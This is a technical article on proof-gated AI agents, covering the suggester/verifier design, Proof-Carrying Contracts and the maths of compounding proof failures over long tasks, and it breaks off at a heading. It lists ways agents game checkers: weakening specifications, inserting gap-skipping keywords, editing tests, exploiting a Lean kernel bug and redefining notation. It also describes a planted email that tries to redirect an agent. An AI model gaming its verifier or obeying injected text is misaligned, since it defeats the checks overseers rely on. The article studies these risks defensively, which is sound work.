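# Compounding verification failure in long tasks of proof-gated agents

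## How a proof-gated agent works and what it does without a proof

A proof-gated agent is an AI system or other program that takes a proposed action only if a proof checker accepts a proof that the action meets a stated condition. If the checker accepts no proof, the agent follows a fallback (also called the default) that its designers fixed in advance. The condition varies by design. For example, it may require that the action be at least as good as the fallback, or that a payment stay within a budget. The idea has two precursors, proof-carrying code and the Gödel machine. In proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, a program comes with a proof of its own safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

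The scheme is simple for a single decision, but a long task needs many proofs in a row. An agent that lacks one of them can stop partway through the task even though it has broken no rule.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding out that 8,051 is not a prime number by trying the primes in order as divisors takes 23 attempts, because the first that works is 83. If the claim comes with the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051, checking it takes one multiplication.

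The gap between checking and finding is much wider for formal proofs. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a checker is a program that applies those rules to each step. This is routine work because the proof is already written. The search for a proof can go on indefinitely, because no general procedure decides every statement in a rich logic. Even when a proof exists, it may be too hard to find in the time available.

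Two extreme examples come from mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, producing roughly 130 billion tokens of text. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude took 11 days to write a proof of that theorem in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Anthropic reports that the only Lean humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A reader can decide whether to believe the result without reading the whole proof, but has to understand the goal statement and the definitions behind it, and trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proof.

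A sound checker accepts a proof only if its steps are valid, so designers can leave the search for proofs to a component they do not trust. An accepted proof is just as reliable if the prover is careless, hijacked or adversarial.

This arrangement requires the trusted side to control the statement being proved. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building verified checkers for untrusted solvers, lists ways an agent can cheat when its reward depends on a passing verdict. The agent can weaken the specification until there is nothing left to prove, insert a keyword that makes the proof language skip a gap, edit the tests, or exploit a bug in the checker. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed such a bug, which let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*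 (2026).

The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct certificate, is much less dangerous. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* says this "costs coverage, never soundness". Nothing unsafe happens, but the agent can't do something it could safely have done, and on a long task that loss of coverage is the whole difficulty.

### The suggester and the verifier

The cleanest statement of the design comes from Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their own interest was in AI systems that build successors like themselves, where a result called Löb's theorem limits how far an agent can trust its own later proofs. The architecture itself doesn't depend on that. It has an untrusted part that proposes actions, the suggester, and a small trusted part that checks proofs, the verifier. One decision goes like this:

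1. The agent receives an observation, o.
2. The suggester takes o and returns either an error or a pair: an action a, and a purported proof, in some fixed formal theory such as standard set theory, that a meets the condition.
3. The verifier checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is invalid, or the suggester returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action for o.

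The statement that the suggester has to prove is the target theorem, a term Fallenstein and Soares take from Schmidhuber:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

EU stands for expected utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good an action is, averaged over the possible outcomes in the agent's model of the world. The condition means that after observing o, the agent can expect at least as much utility from a as from its fallback, which is what it would do by default. The agent never has to calculate either number. It only needs a definition of EU in the language of the theory, so a suggester can prove the comparison without knowing either value, using a general argument such as that a does everything the fallback does plus one harmless thing.

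Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, calls agents of this kind "meliorizing" because they start from a default and accept only changes for the better. He writes that the proof shows the action yields more expected utility than the fallback, but his formula has the same ≥ sign, which also allows equal utility, a difference that matters below.

The agent does at least as well as its fallback if its theory is sound, meaning that everything the theory proves is true. If the verifier accepts no proof, the agent takes the fallback action, so the two do equally well. If the verifier accepts a proof for an action a, the agent takes a, and the theory proves that EU(o, a) is at least EU(o, fallback(o)). Because the theory is sound, this inequality is true. The argument assumes nothing about the suggester, so it holds even if the suggester returns random strings.

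The guarantee assumes that the theory is sound and the checker is correct. It also depends on the definition of EU, since a valid proof about a bad model can still lead to a bad action. Finally, the inequality compares only averages. Suppose the fallback is to do nothing, which always gives a utility of 0.5, while action a gives 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a is 0.9, so the proof succeeds, but one time in ten the agent ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

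The result guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the fallback in expectation, but not that it does better. A suggester that always returns an error satisfies this guarantee. So does one that always proposes the fallback action, since EU(o, fallback(o)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)) is trivial to prove. A strict inequality would rule out this proof, but without a proof the agent would take the fallback anyway.

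Fallenstein and Soares explicitly divide the work of making an agent "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", a phrase they borrow from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The verifier and the fallback are responsible for avoiding destruction. They propose "do nothing" as a starting fallback, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester is responsible for making the agent beneficial, and nobody proves anything about how well it will do that.

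A proof may be missing for several reasons. The target theorem may be false, in which case the gate has worked as intended. The theorem may be true but unprovable in the chosen theory. The suggester may not have found an existing proof in the time it had, or the checker may have rejected a valid one. The agent responds the same way in every case, and the cases look alike from the outside. This doesn't harm safety, but it makes long tasks harder to finish because more search helps in only some of the cases.

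### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The 2014 design was theoretical, with one observation and one action. In October 2026, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) described a version for present-day AI agents that act through tools, which are functions that, for example, book a hotel, send a document or make a payment. Two parties, such as a family and a travel agency, sign a contract in a formal language. The agency's agent then works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, where every tool call it makes must carry a proof, written in Lean in the paper's implementation.

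The contract contains a constraint that must hold at every moment, and a model of each tool that lists every state the system might pass through while the tool runs. The Airlock also shows the agent a view of the current state, with private details hidden. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock itself writes down the statement to prove. For every state that fits what the agent can see and that satisfies the constraint, two things must be true:

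- the tool's model admits at least one state for this call;
- every state the model admits satisfies the constraint.

The first requirement stops a call that the model does not cover at all from passing, since "every state it admits is fine" is true when there are no such states. The Airlock forms the statement itself because an agent that wrote its own could quietly redefine it to mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents did much the same to a Lean submission system by changing the notation.

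Unlike the target theorem of 2014, this condition makes no comparison with a fallback. It is stricter in that the constraint must hold in every modelled outcome, however good the average result, but looser in that it allows pointless calls that don't violate the constraint.

If the kernel accepts the proof, the call runs. If not, nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason as an error message, much as a programmer does from a compiler. It can then repair the proof or choose another action. In a worked illustration, not an experiment, the agent has to book three nights within 2,000 euros, use only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, send the passport to nobody but the consulate, and obtain a visa. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to be proved is false and no proof can succeed. The agent requests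 a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It moves on to another hotel, which is rated 8, and books a night for 900 euros. Later, a planted email contains an instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock rejects that call because there is no proof that the recipient is on the approved list, not because it has detected a scam.

Doing nothing while an agent searches for proofs is not always safe, so the Airlock has its own control routine, which runs between calls and takes the place of the fallback. Depending on the state it reads, the routine waits, corrects something, or ends the contract in an agreed way, for example with a refund. One of the paper's examples is an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. With, say, a budget of 1,000 euros, jobs that cost up to 20 euros an hour, and half an hour needed to shut them all down, the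 routine can safely wait another hour only if the current bill plus 20 × 1.5 = 30 euros stays within the budget. Once the bill passes 970 euros, it has to act. This kind of fallback needs a reserve, which the contract stops the agent from spending.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. Under the commitment theorem, the constraint holds at every instant from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests and purported proofs the agent submits. The theorem assumes that the checker is sound, the tool models cover everything the tools can do, the control routine preserves the constraint, and the Airlock runs as specified. None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions. Applying the result to the world, and not just to the system's records, requires further assumptions, including that the records describe the world correctly and that the agent cannot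 bypass the Airlock.

Under the completion theorem, a standard contract can end in at most one of three ways. It may be void because the conditions for starting did not hold. It may be settled, in which case the goal held when settlement began and the agent gets paid. Or the control routine may terminate it after finding one of the agreed conditions for stopping. So payment implies that the agent reached the goal, but despite its name, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach it. If a contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by that date. If an agency's agent never found a proof, its contract would run for 30 days and end in a refund, which is consistent with both theorems.

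The paper's guarantees are safety properties, meaning that nothing forbidden ever happens, whereas finishing a job is a liveness property, meaning that something wanted eventually happens. The paper states that whether the agent can carry out its task depends on its ability to find proofs, and leaves measuring that ability to future work. Even an agent that finds proofs easily might not finish its task. In the travel contract, it could certify a first night at 1,900 euros, since that respects the budget, and then have 100 euros for the other two nights.

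Measurements from a related design show that an agent held to a floor can end up doing little useful work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also places a Lean-based gate in front of an agent's tools, but it verifies the gate's decision procedure once, when the policy is built, and the agent supplies no proofs. On a customer-service benchmark, agents without the gate executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the gate they executed none, and when refused agents were also told the reason, task success did not change significantly (72.7 percent without the gate, 70.9 with it). On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to attacks, the agents were allowed to read data but not change it. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, down from 57.9, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 percent to 12.5.

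Proof search can't have caused that drop, because none was run. Many of the tasks required the agent to write something, which the policy blocked. In the telecom part, where harmless tasks required no writing, success didn't change. Still, the drop fairly illustrates how a gate that rarely approves actions keeps its guarantee but leaves most of the work undone.

### Twenty batches of hospital records

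Suppose, as a running example, that a hospital wants an AI agent to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. The agent divides the records into 20 batches and works through them in order. For each batch, the suggester writes a script to move the records and a proof that the script neither loses nor alters any of them. The verifier checks the proof, and if it accepts, the script runs. If the suggester has not found a valid proof within its search limit, say an hour per batch, the agent uses its fallback and leaves the remaining records where they are.

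The horizon, n, is the number of steps that need a proof. Here n = 20. The agent may take hundreds of other steps, such as reading tables or writing a log, but these don't count towards n unless the gate covers them.

The certification chance, p, is the probability that the suggester finds a valid proof for a given step within the allowed effort. Proofs found through repairs or fresh attempts within the hour count. If p is 0.95, the suggester succeeds on average for 95 out of 100 such batches. This differs from the probability that a script is safe, because a correct script can still go unproved. For example, the two databases might store dates differently, and the suggester might not find a fact about calendars that the proof needs. p depends on the statement to be proved and the effort allowed as well as on the suggester, so two hours of search would presumably give a higher p than one.

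Suppose the agent moves seven batches and then finds no proof for the eighth. It is now in a stall, meaning it has no accepted proof for any useful next step. Its certified progress, the part of the task completed by steps with accepted proofs, is seven batches out of 20. A stall need not be permanent, since the agent might find the proof if the hospital allowed another hour.

At that point every record is intact, which is all the proofs covered. But seven batches are in the new database and 13 are in the old one, so a doctor looking for a patient's history may have to search both. The fallback leaves the records where they are instead of returning them to the old database. The hospital might well prefer an untouched old database to a migration that stopped a third of the way through. A proof of the target theorem in its 2014 form would have to account for that preference before the first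 batch moved, because the expected utility of starting depends on how likely the agent is to stall later. The simpler condition, that no record is lost or altered, does not include that preference.

With p at 0.95, the agent is unlikely to stall at any particular batch. But it has to get past 20 of them, and on the simplest assumption, its chances of getting past each one multiply.

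## How per-step chances of finding a proof multiply

If the hospital's agent has a chance p = 0.95 of finding each proof, its chance of moving the first batch is 0.95. Its chance of moving the first two is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and its chance of moving all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. It therefore stalls before the end nearly two times in three.

### What the product assumes

In general, the chance of finishing is p^n if three assumptions hold. The task requires all n steps, so completing 19 batches out of 20 counts as a failure. The agent has the same chance p of certifying each step, regardless of how the other steps turned out. Finally, the agent gets one hour of search per batch and cannot retry a batch that fails.

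*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same formula for a chain of reasoning steps and adds an upper bound. If each step has chance ε of failing, all N steps succeed with chance (1 − ε)^N, which is never more than e^(−εN). Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, a task with 1/ε steps finishes at most about 37 percent of the time. The hospital reaches 1/ε steps at 20 batches, and would reach it at 100 if p were 0.99.

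Unequal difficulty among the steps doesn't raise the agent's chance of finishing. If the steps are still independent, that chance is the product of their separate chances of success, and for a given average the product is largest when the chances are all equal. If ten batches always succeed and ten succeed 90 percent of the time, the average is also 0.95, but the agent gets through all 20 only 35 percent of the time.

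Dependence between steps can change the answer much more. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold whether or not the steps are independent. The chance of finishing is at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure chances, and at most the success chance of the weakest step. For the hospital, those limits are 0 and 95 percent. The agent would reach the upper limit if a single fact about calendars decided every proof, so that it found either all 20 or none. It would reach the lower limit if the suggester failed on exactly one batch in every migration, a different batch each time. So the hospital can infer very little from p without measuring how the failures cluster. With p at 0.99, the limits are much tighter, 80 and 99 percent, and the product, 82 percent, is close to the worst case.

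### What an unfinished task is worth

The premise that the task needs every step concerns value, and has nothing to do with proof search. Suppose the hospital can't switch off the old database until everything has moved, and a partial migration is worth exactly as much to it as no migration. Let V be the value of finishing and F the value of the fallback. The expected value of running the agent is then

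F + p^n × (V − F).

As n grows, p^n shrinks towards zero and the whole expression approaches F. This is decay toward the default: the expected value of running the agent approaches the value of its fallback as the horizon grows. With V at 1 and F at 0.5, the agent is worth 0.68 on a task of 20 batches and 0.503 on one of 100. An agent that almost always ends up with the fallback's value still meets the guarantee of the 2014 design. (If a half-finished migration is worse than an untouched database, the expected value can drop below F.)

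The decay is much milder if each batch is useful by itself. Suppose each of the hospital's clinics uses only one batch, and the agent skips any batch it can't certify. The agent then moves np = 19 batches on average. The per-batch chances don't compound, and the calculation doesn't require independence, because averages add whether or not the failures cluster.

The hospital's agent as first described does something in between, because it stops at the first failure. It moves batch 1 with chance p, batch 2 only if both of the first two proofs succeed, with chance p², and so on. The expected number of batches is the sum

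p + p² + … + p^n = p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p),

which is about 12 for the hospital.

| Batches (n), at p = 0.95 | Chance of moving all of them | Average moved, skipping failures | Average moved, stopping at the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 19 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95 | 18.9 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 190 | 19.0 |

Only the chance of moving everything collapses exponentially. The average for an agent that stops at the first failure levels off at p/(1 − p), which is 19, and giving it a longer task gets the hospital nothing more. Whether that counts as decay depends on the unit. If every batch has a fixed value, the agent keeps a gain of about 19 batches over the fallback at any horizon. If the hospital cuts the same records into more pieces, 19 of them are a smaller and smaller share, under a tenth when there are 200. That share falls roughly as 1/n, which is slow next to p^n. (Smaller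 batches would presumably be easier to prove things about, so p would not stay at 0.95.)

The value of partial completion depends on the task. A trip that needs three nights' accommodation is worth little with only two booked, whereas each request completed in a backlog of unrelated refunds is useful on its own. A 36 percent chance of completing every step is the right measure for the trip, but it badly understates how much of the refund work would get done.

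### Retries

An agent that stalls can usually try again. Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds with chance q, and the agent makes up to k independent attempts at a step. All k fail with chance (1 − q)^k, so

p = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Aksu derives the same formula for any gate that samples candidates until one passes.

With a fairly weak suggester (q = 0.6) and a task of 100 steps, an agent that makes one attempt per step has essentially no chance of finishing. Five attempts per step raise p to 0.990 and the chance of finishing to 36 percent. Doubling the attempts to ten raises p to 0.9999 and the chance of finishing to 99 percent.

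The reason is that failure at a step shrinks exponentially with k, while the number of places to fail grows only in proportion to n. The chance that at least one of the n steps stays unproved is at most n(1 − q)^k. To keep this below some small δ, the agent needs

k ≥ ln(n/δ) / ln(1/(1 − q)),

which grows with the logarithm of n. At q = 0.6, five more attempts cut the failure chance about a hundredfold. So 10 attempts per step are enough for 100 steps, 15 for 10,000 and 20 for a million, each time with about a 99 percent chance of finishing.

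Those figures are limits that the agent rarely reaches, because it stops searching once it finds a proof. On average it makes fewer than 1/q attempts per step (1.67 here), however high the limit. The logarithm describes how many attempts the agent must be allowed at the step that takes the most.

A result from outside theorem proving has the same form. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by three votes, and it made no errors. The required margin grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. Their method has no checker, so it works only where the right answer is the most likely one. A proof-gated agent needs just one good attempt per step. Even at q = 0.05,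 where a vote would normally go to some wrong answer, 180 attempts per step would give it a 99 percent chance of completing 100 steps.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but that assumption can easily fail when an agent sees its own failed attempts. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) gave two models up to 64 attempts at each of 11 hard competition problems in Lean, with a separate set of problems for each model. DeepSeek-Prover, a specialised prover, found a proof in 75.3 percent of cases when it started afresh each time, but in only 24.5 percent when its prompt contained its earlier failed proofs and the checker's error messages. The general-purpose model Qwen scored 62.8 percent afresh and 44.5 percent with its earlier failures in the prompt, though with so few problems that gap could be due to chance. Copying seems to explain part of the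 drop, since DeepSeek-Prover reproduced the failed proof it had just seen in about 61 percent of its answers in a related test.

Starting over isn't always best, though. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) kept stronger models working on a single Lean file and periodically condensed the history into verified progress and lessons learned. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, extending one attempt could cost less than starting new ones. The formula describes fresh attempts, so an agent that makes progress between attempts can succeed more often than it predicts.

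The other assumption, that every step has the same q, causes larger errors when it is false. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but that the average over many problems can fall only as a power of that number, because a tail of problems has a tiny chance of success per attempt. If q varies evenly between 0 and 1 from step to step, the average chance of failure at a step after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). For a 99 percent chance of finishing 100 steps, the agent then has to allow about 10,000 attempts per step, compared with 14 if q were 0.5 at every step. With varying q, the average number of attempts per step would still be only about ten, but a few steps would take thousands, and an agent with a lower limit would stall on them.

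### Bad luck and steps that no search can prove

At the far end of that tail, q is zero, so the agent can never find a proof. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of being like this, the agent's chance of completing 100 steps is at most 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, however long it searches.

| Attempts per step (q = 0.6, n = 100) | Chance of finishing, every step provable | Chance of finishing, 1% of steps unprovable |
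|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 36% | 13% |
| 7 | 85% | 31% |
| 10 | 99% | 36% |
| No limit | 100% | 37% |

Whether a second hour of search helps depends on why 5 percent of the hospital's batches fail, which p alone doesn't show. If the failures are all bad luck, a second, independent hour raises p to 0.9975 and the chance of finishing from 36 to 95 percent. If they are all batches that this suggester can never handle, the second hour doesn't help.

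Each failed attempt makes it more likely that a step is unprovable. With q at 0.6 and 1 percent of steps unprovable, a step that has resisted five attempts is about equally likely to be unlucky or unprovable. After ten failed attempts, the chance that it is unprovable is 99 percent, and the agent would do better to try a different action, which it often can. A failed search for a proof about one script doesn't rule out a proof about another. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agent similarly gave up on one hotel and booked another. A step puts a real ceiling on the chance of success only if the agent can find no acceptable action with a proof.

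Tests of current provers suggest that bad luck explains little of their repeated failure. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a proof search for Lean and ran it three times on the competition theorems that a first round of sampling had left unsolved. With Claude Haiku 5.5, 69 theorems remained. The search proved 34 of them in every run, 27 in none, and 8 in only some. If all 69 had been equally hard, with the same overall success rate, about 51 would have varied between runs. With GPT-6 Luna, it proved 49 of 95 theorems in every run, 35 in none, and 11 in only some. Each run included many attempts, so this doesn't show that the result of a single attempt is predictable. But if an agent has failed at a step after a reasonable number of attempts, the same number again is unlikely to help.

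A stronger prover could probably prove many of those 27 theorems, which come from a benchmark of competition problems. Moalla and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which is drawn from an undergraduate mathematics competition, and they describe this as every solvable one. For an agent of that strength, the ceiling comes almost entirely from statements that nobody could prove. If 2 in 672 steps were like that, the ceiling would be 74 percent for 100 steps and 23 percent for 500.

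Some statements are unprovable because they are false as written. The same researchers ran their system on open conjectures and found several that it could disprove in a few lines, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of AI agents that write verified programs, reports that all but one of the models it tested proved 12 specifications in a software benchmark impossible to satisfy, and the other proved 11. A disproof helps an agent on a long task because it ends the search and shows that the specification needs fixing.

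Outdated notation can also make a statement impossible to prove, whether or not it is true. Thirty of Li and Li's problems (out of 167 for one model and 137 for the other) use a notation for sums that the installed version of Lean's mathematical library no longer accepts, and every method failed on all 30. A person could repair such a statement in minutes, but no number of proof attempts would succeed without that repair.

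### How this differs from compounding errors

The same product appears in discussions of agents that use no proofs. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) starts from a success chance of p^n for n dependent steps, so an agent with a 0.95 chance of getting each step right completes ten steps about 60 percent of the time. The best-known version of the argument measures length in human working time instead of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task.

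If so, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of all two-hour tasks. It succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR estimated 15 minutes for 80 percent success and 59 minutes for 50 percent, a ratio of about a quarter. The hospital's agent has a half-life of 13.5 batches. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that AI agents of the time were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

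By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a curve with one extra parameter for whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. The estimate for every model pointed to a falling risk, which would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life predicts, and worse at short ones.

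In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that the curves can't support this conclusion because tasks differ in risk, a problem Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure at every step and the other half a 10 percent risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5 percent. Most of the runs that survive 20 steps are on the low-risk tasks, so the average at step 21 is only 2.2 percent, even though the risk within each task is constant.

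Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations. If the risk per minute is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed exactly as often as one run of a 60-minute task, even when easy and hard tasks are mixed. If the risk falls during a task, the matching single run is longer than 60 minutes, and if the risk rises, it is shorter. Zhao found no good evidence of a falling risk in METR's repeated runs. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggest a rising risk. That result assumes, among other things, that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the newer release, it disappears if Zhao keeps only tasks with measured human times. Even if the rise is real, it might only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. A constant rate is therefore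 still a reasonable first guess, which neither side has refuted.

But METR's data describe agents that act without proofs, so p there is the chance of doing a step correctly. A proof-gated agent has to do the step correctly and also prove it. Suppose that 98 percent of the hospital's scripts are correct and that the suggester finds proofs for 97 percent of the correct ones, which puts p at about 0.95. An agent without a gate would move all 20 batches correctly 67 percent of the time. The rest of the time it would finish with some records lost or altered, and perhaps nobody would notice for months. The gated agent would finish only 36 percent of the time, but whenever it stopped early, every record would still be intact.

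The gated agent also knows where it failed, so the retry calculation applies to it. An ungated agent with a bad result after 20 steps may not know which step to redo, or that anything is wrong. Adding an unreliable check doesn't necessarily fix this. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* calculates when a loop of checking and correcting does harm. Suppose an agent is right 95 percent of the time, and a check catches 80 percent of its errors and repairs half of those. If the check also flags 10 percent of the correct steps, and the agent ruins 30 percent of those while trying to correct them, its reliability drops to 94 percent. A sound proof checker can't do this damage, because rejecting a good script leaves the records unchanged.

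Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, measured the trade-off in a related design whose gates are executable checks, such as software tests, instead of proofs. The system may report success only if every check on its path has run and passed, and a check that wrongly rejects good work can only make it stall. Over 1,050 runs, it succeeded 85 times, falsely reported success 10 times and stalled 928 times. StateFlow, a similar system without the enforced checks, succeeded 293 times on the same tasks and falsely reported success 263 times. The gated system's success reports were correct 89 percent of the time, against 53 percent for StateFlow, but it reported success in only 9 percent of its runs. Few of the stalls came from long chains of steps, since in 866 of the 928 an audit rejected the plan before the agent took any action.

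## Whether steps succeed and fail independently

The hospital's 36 percent was calculated on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to succeed with a batch whether or not it succeeded with the one before. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow a test of that assumption on proofs about software. AI agents finish far less often than the product p^n predicts in one benchmark, and far more often in the other. Both results are consistent with *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents in long tasks, which treats independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law.

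### Proofs that have to support later steps

Fang, He and colleagues (2026) built long proof tasks out of short ones in *CODEWALK*. They started with Rust functions that already had proofs in Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code. They chained the functions so that each one's output became the next one's input, and deleted the proofs. A model then had to write enough proofs for Verus to accept the whole chain. The benchmark has 100 tasks at each of four lengths.

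| Functions in the chain | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Sol if independent | Kimi-K3 | Kimi-K3 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% | 69.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 83% | 57.9% | 68% |
| 10 | 0% | 54% | 0% | 28% |

With about 100 tasks per level, Kimi-K3's shortfalls at two and three functions could be due to chance, but its zero successes at ten functions could not. GPT-5.6-Sol is far below the prediction at every length. It also does better than Kimi-K3 on single steps but much worse at three functions, so a buyer can't rely on single-step success even to choose the better model for longer tasks.

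Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the demands on each function's contract. A contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which is guaranteed afterwards. In one of their two-function tasks, the first function takes the last letter of each word in a list, and the second checks whether any of those letters is a z. Verus checks a call using only the called function's contract, not its code. A proof that the first function never crashes would be valid but not enough, because the end result depends on exactly which letters that function returns. If the second function accepted only non-empty lists, the first one's contract would also have to guarantee a non-empty list, which is unnecessary when the first function is used alone.

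The hospital could easily have the same problem. Suppose batch 12 contains prescriptions that refer to patients in batch 3, and the proof for batch 12 requires every patient number in the new database to be unique. For batch 3, the agent only has to prove that the script doesn't lose or alter any records, so it doesn't have to prove that the patient numbers are unique.

The limit on effort may also explain part of the drop. Every task was limited to ten rounds of repair and 80 minutes, and all of GPT-5.6-Sol's rejected proofs at two and three functions had used all ten rounds. Three functions presumably need more repairs than one, so the model had less effort to spend on each. If steps were independent, p would have to fall from 0.94 to about 0.70 per function to explain the result at three functions. The results can't separate the effect of less effort per function from that of more demanding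 contracts. At ten functions, Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs, but the final check rejected them all because each left out part of what the model was supposed to prove.

A second experiment by the same researchers, with bugs in place of proofs, shows the effect of combining tasks more clearly. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed all 200 bugs it received one at a time, so if successes were independent, it would also fix every bug in combined tasks of any length. It fixed both bugs in 86.5 percent of tasks where two shared a file, and all three in 78.6 percent of tasks with three linked bugs. Part of the difficulty was finding the bugs, since the models received one list of failing tests and weren't told how many bugs there were. Multiplying the single-bug success rates gave about the right result only for the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, which fixed 17.5 percent of the pairs and 6.5 percent of the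 triples, against predictions of 19 and 8 percent.

### Failures that come in clusters

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They gave agents 43 software repositories in Lean, with 9 to 203 specifications each and 2,705 in all. A specification is a statement about the code that needs a proof, such as that a newly opened bank account has a balance of zero. In the main version of the test, the agent has 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs, and it completes a repository only if it proves every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning effort than its default, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 repositories.

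An average repository has about 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3 percent chance of success, the agent would complete a repository of that size about 0.02 percent of the time. Sizes vary widely, and small repositories are much easier to finish. The smallest, with nine specifications, would have a 29 percent chance. Adding up the chances for all 43 repositories gives an expected 0.75 completions, but the agent actually completed 27. The 87.3 percent figure pools all specifications, which gives large repositories more weight, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the average of the repositories' own rates is nearly the same, at 85.8 percent.

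The product doesn't account for how unevenly the failures are distributed. GPT-5.5 left 343 specifications unproved, and 176 of them were in three repositories where it proved nothing. Some of this unevenness arises because one module that doesn't compile voids every proof in its repository. Claude Opus 4.8 left three functions empty in a data-compression library and scored 0 out of 127. It had proved 116 of the same specifications in a second version of the test, which supplies the code and requires only proofs.

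A missing idea can also block many proofs at once. One repository describes a "piggy bank", a small program that holds money on a blockchain. All four agents, in both versions of the test, proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. Each of the 17 concerns a single call, such as the requirement that inserting a negative amount fails. The six concern every state that some sequence of calls could reach, such as the requirement that the recorded balance always matches the money the program holds. Proving the six takes an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that no call can make false, and no agent found one that was strong enough.

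Finding the right idea has the opposite effect, because one shared lemma (a smaller result proved along the way) can make several proofs easy. In an earlier round of testing, GPT-5.5 left seven of 79 specifications unproved in a repository for a deposit contract because it lacked a single lemma. In the final round it proved all 79. Across all agents and both versions, the agents completed repositories 82 times. In 80 of those completions, at least one lemma that the agent had written served two or more specifications, and in 65, one served five or more. Helper lemmas typically made up more than 70 percent of the proof text. These counts cover only completed repositories, so they don't prove that sharing lemmas caused the success, but they do suggest why successes cluster.

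Agents fail most often on specifications whose proofs need many layers of helper lemmas. Ye and colleagues counted the layers under each specification in GPT-5.5's completed proofs, then checked how the other runs had done on that specification. When the agents wrote their own code, they proved 84 percent of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas and 51 percent of those that needed four or more layers. With the code supplied, the figures were 80 and 39 percent.

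The two benchmarks' results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure p in different places. Fang and colleagues measured it on single functions and then joined the functions, so any difficulty added by joining appears as a shortfall. Ye and colleagues measured it inside whole repositories, so their 87.3 percent already reflects the difficulty of making proofs fit together, and the remaining gap comes from clustering. A hospital that multiplies success rates from isolated batches will therefore overestimate its agent's chance of completing a migration if later proofs rely on earlier ones. Multiplying the average rate from many complete migrations will probably underestimate that chance.

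### Why the average misleads

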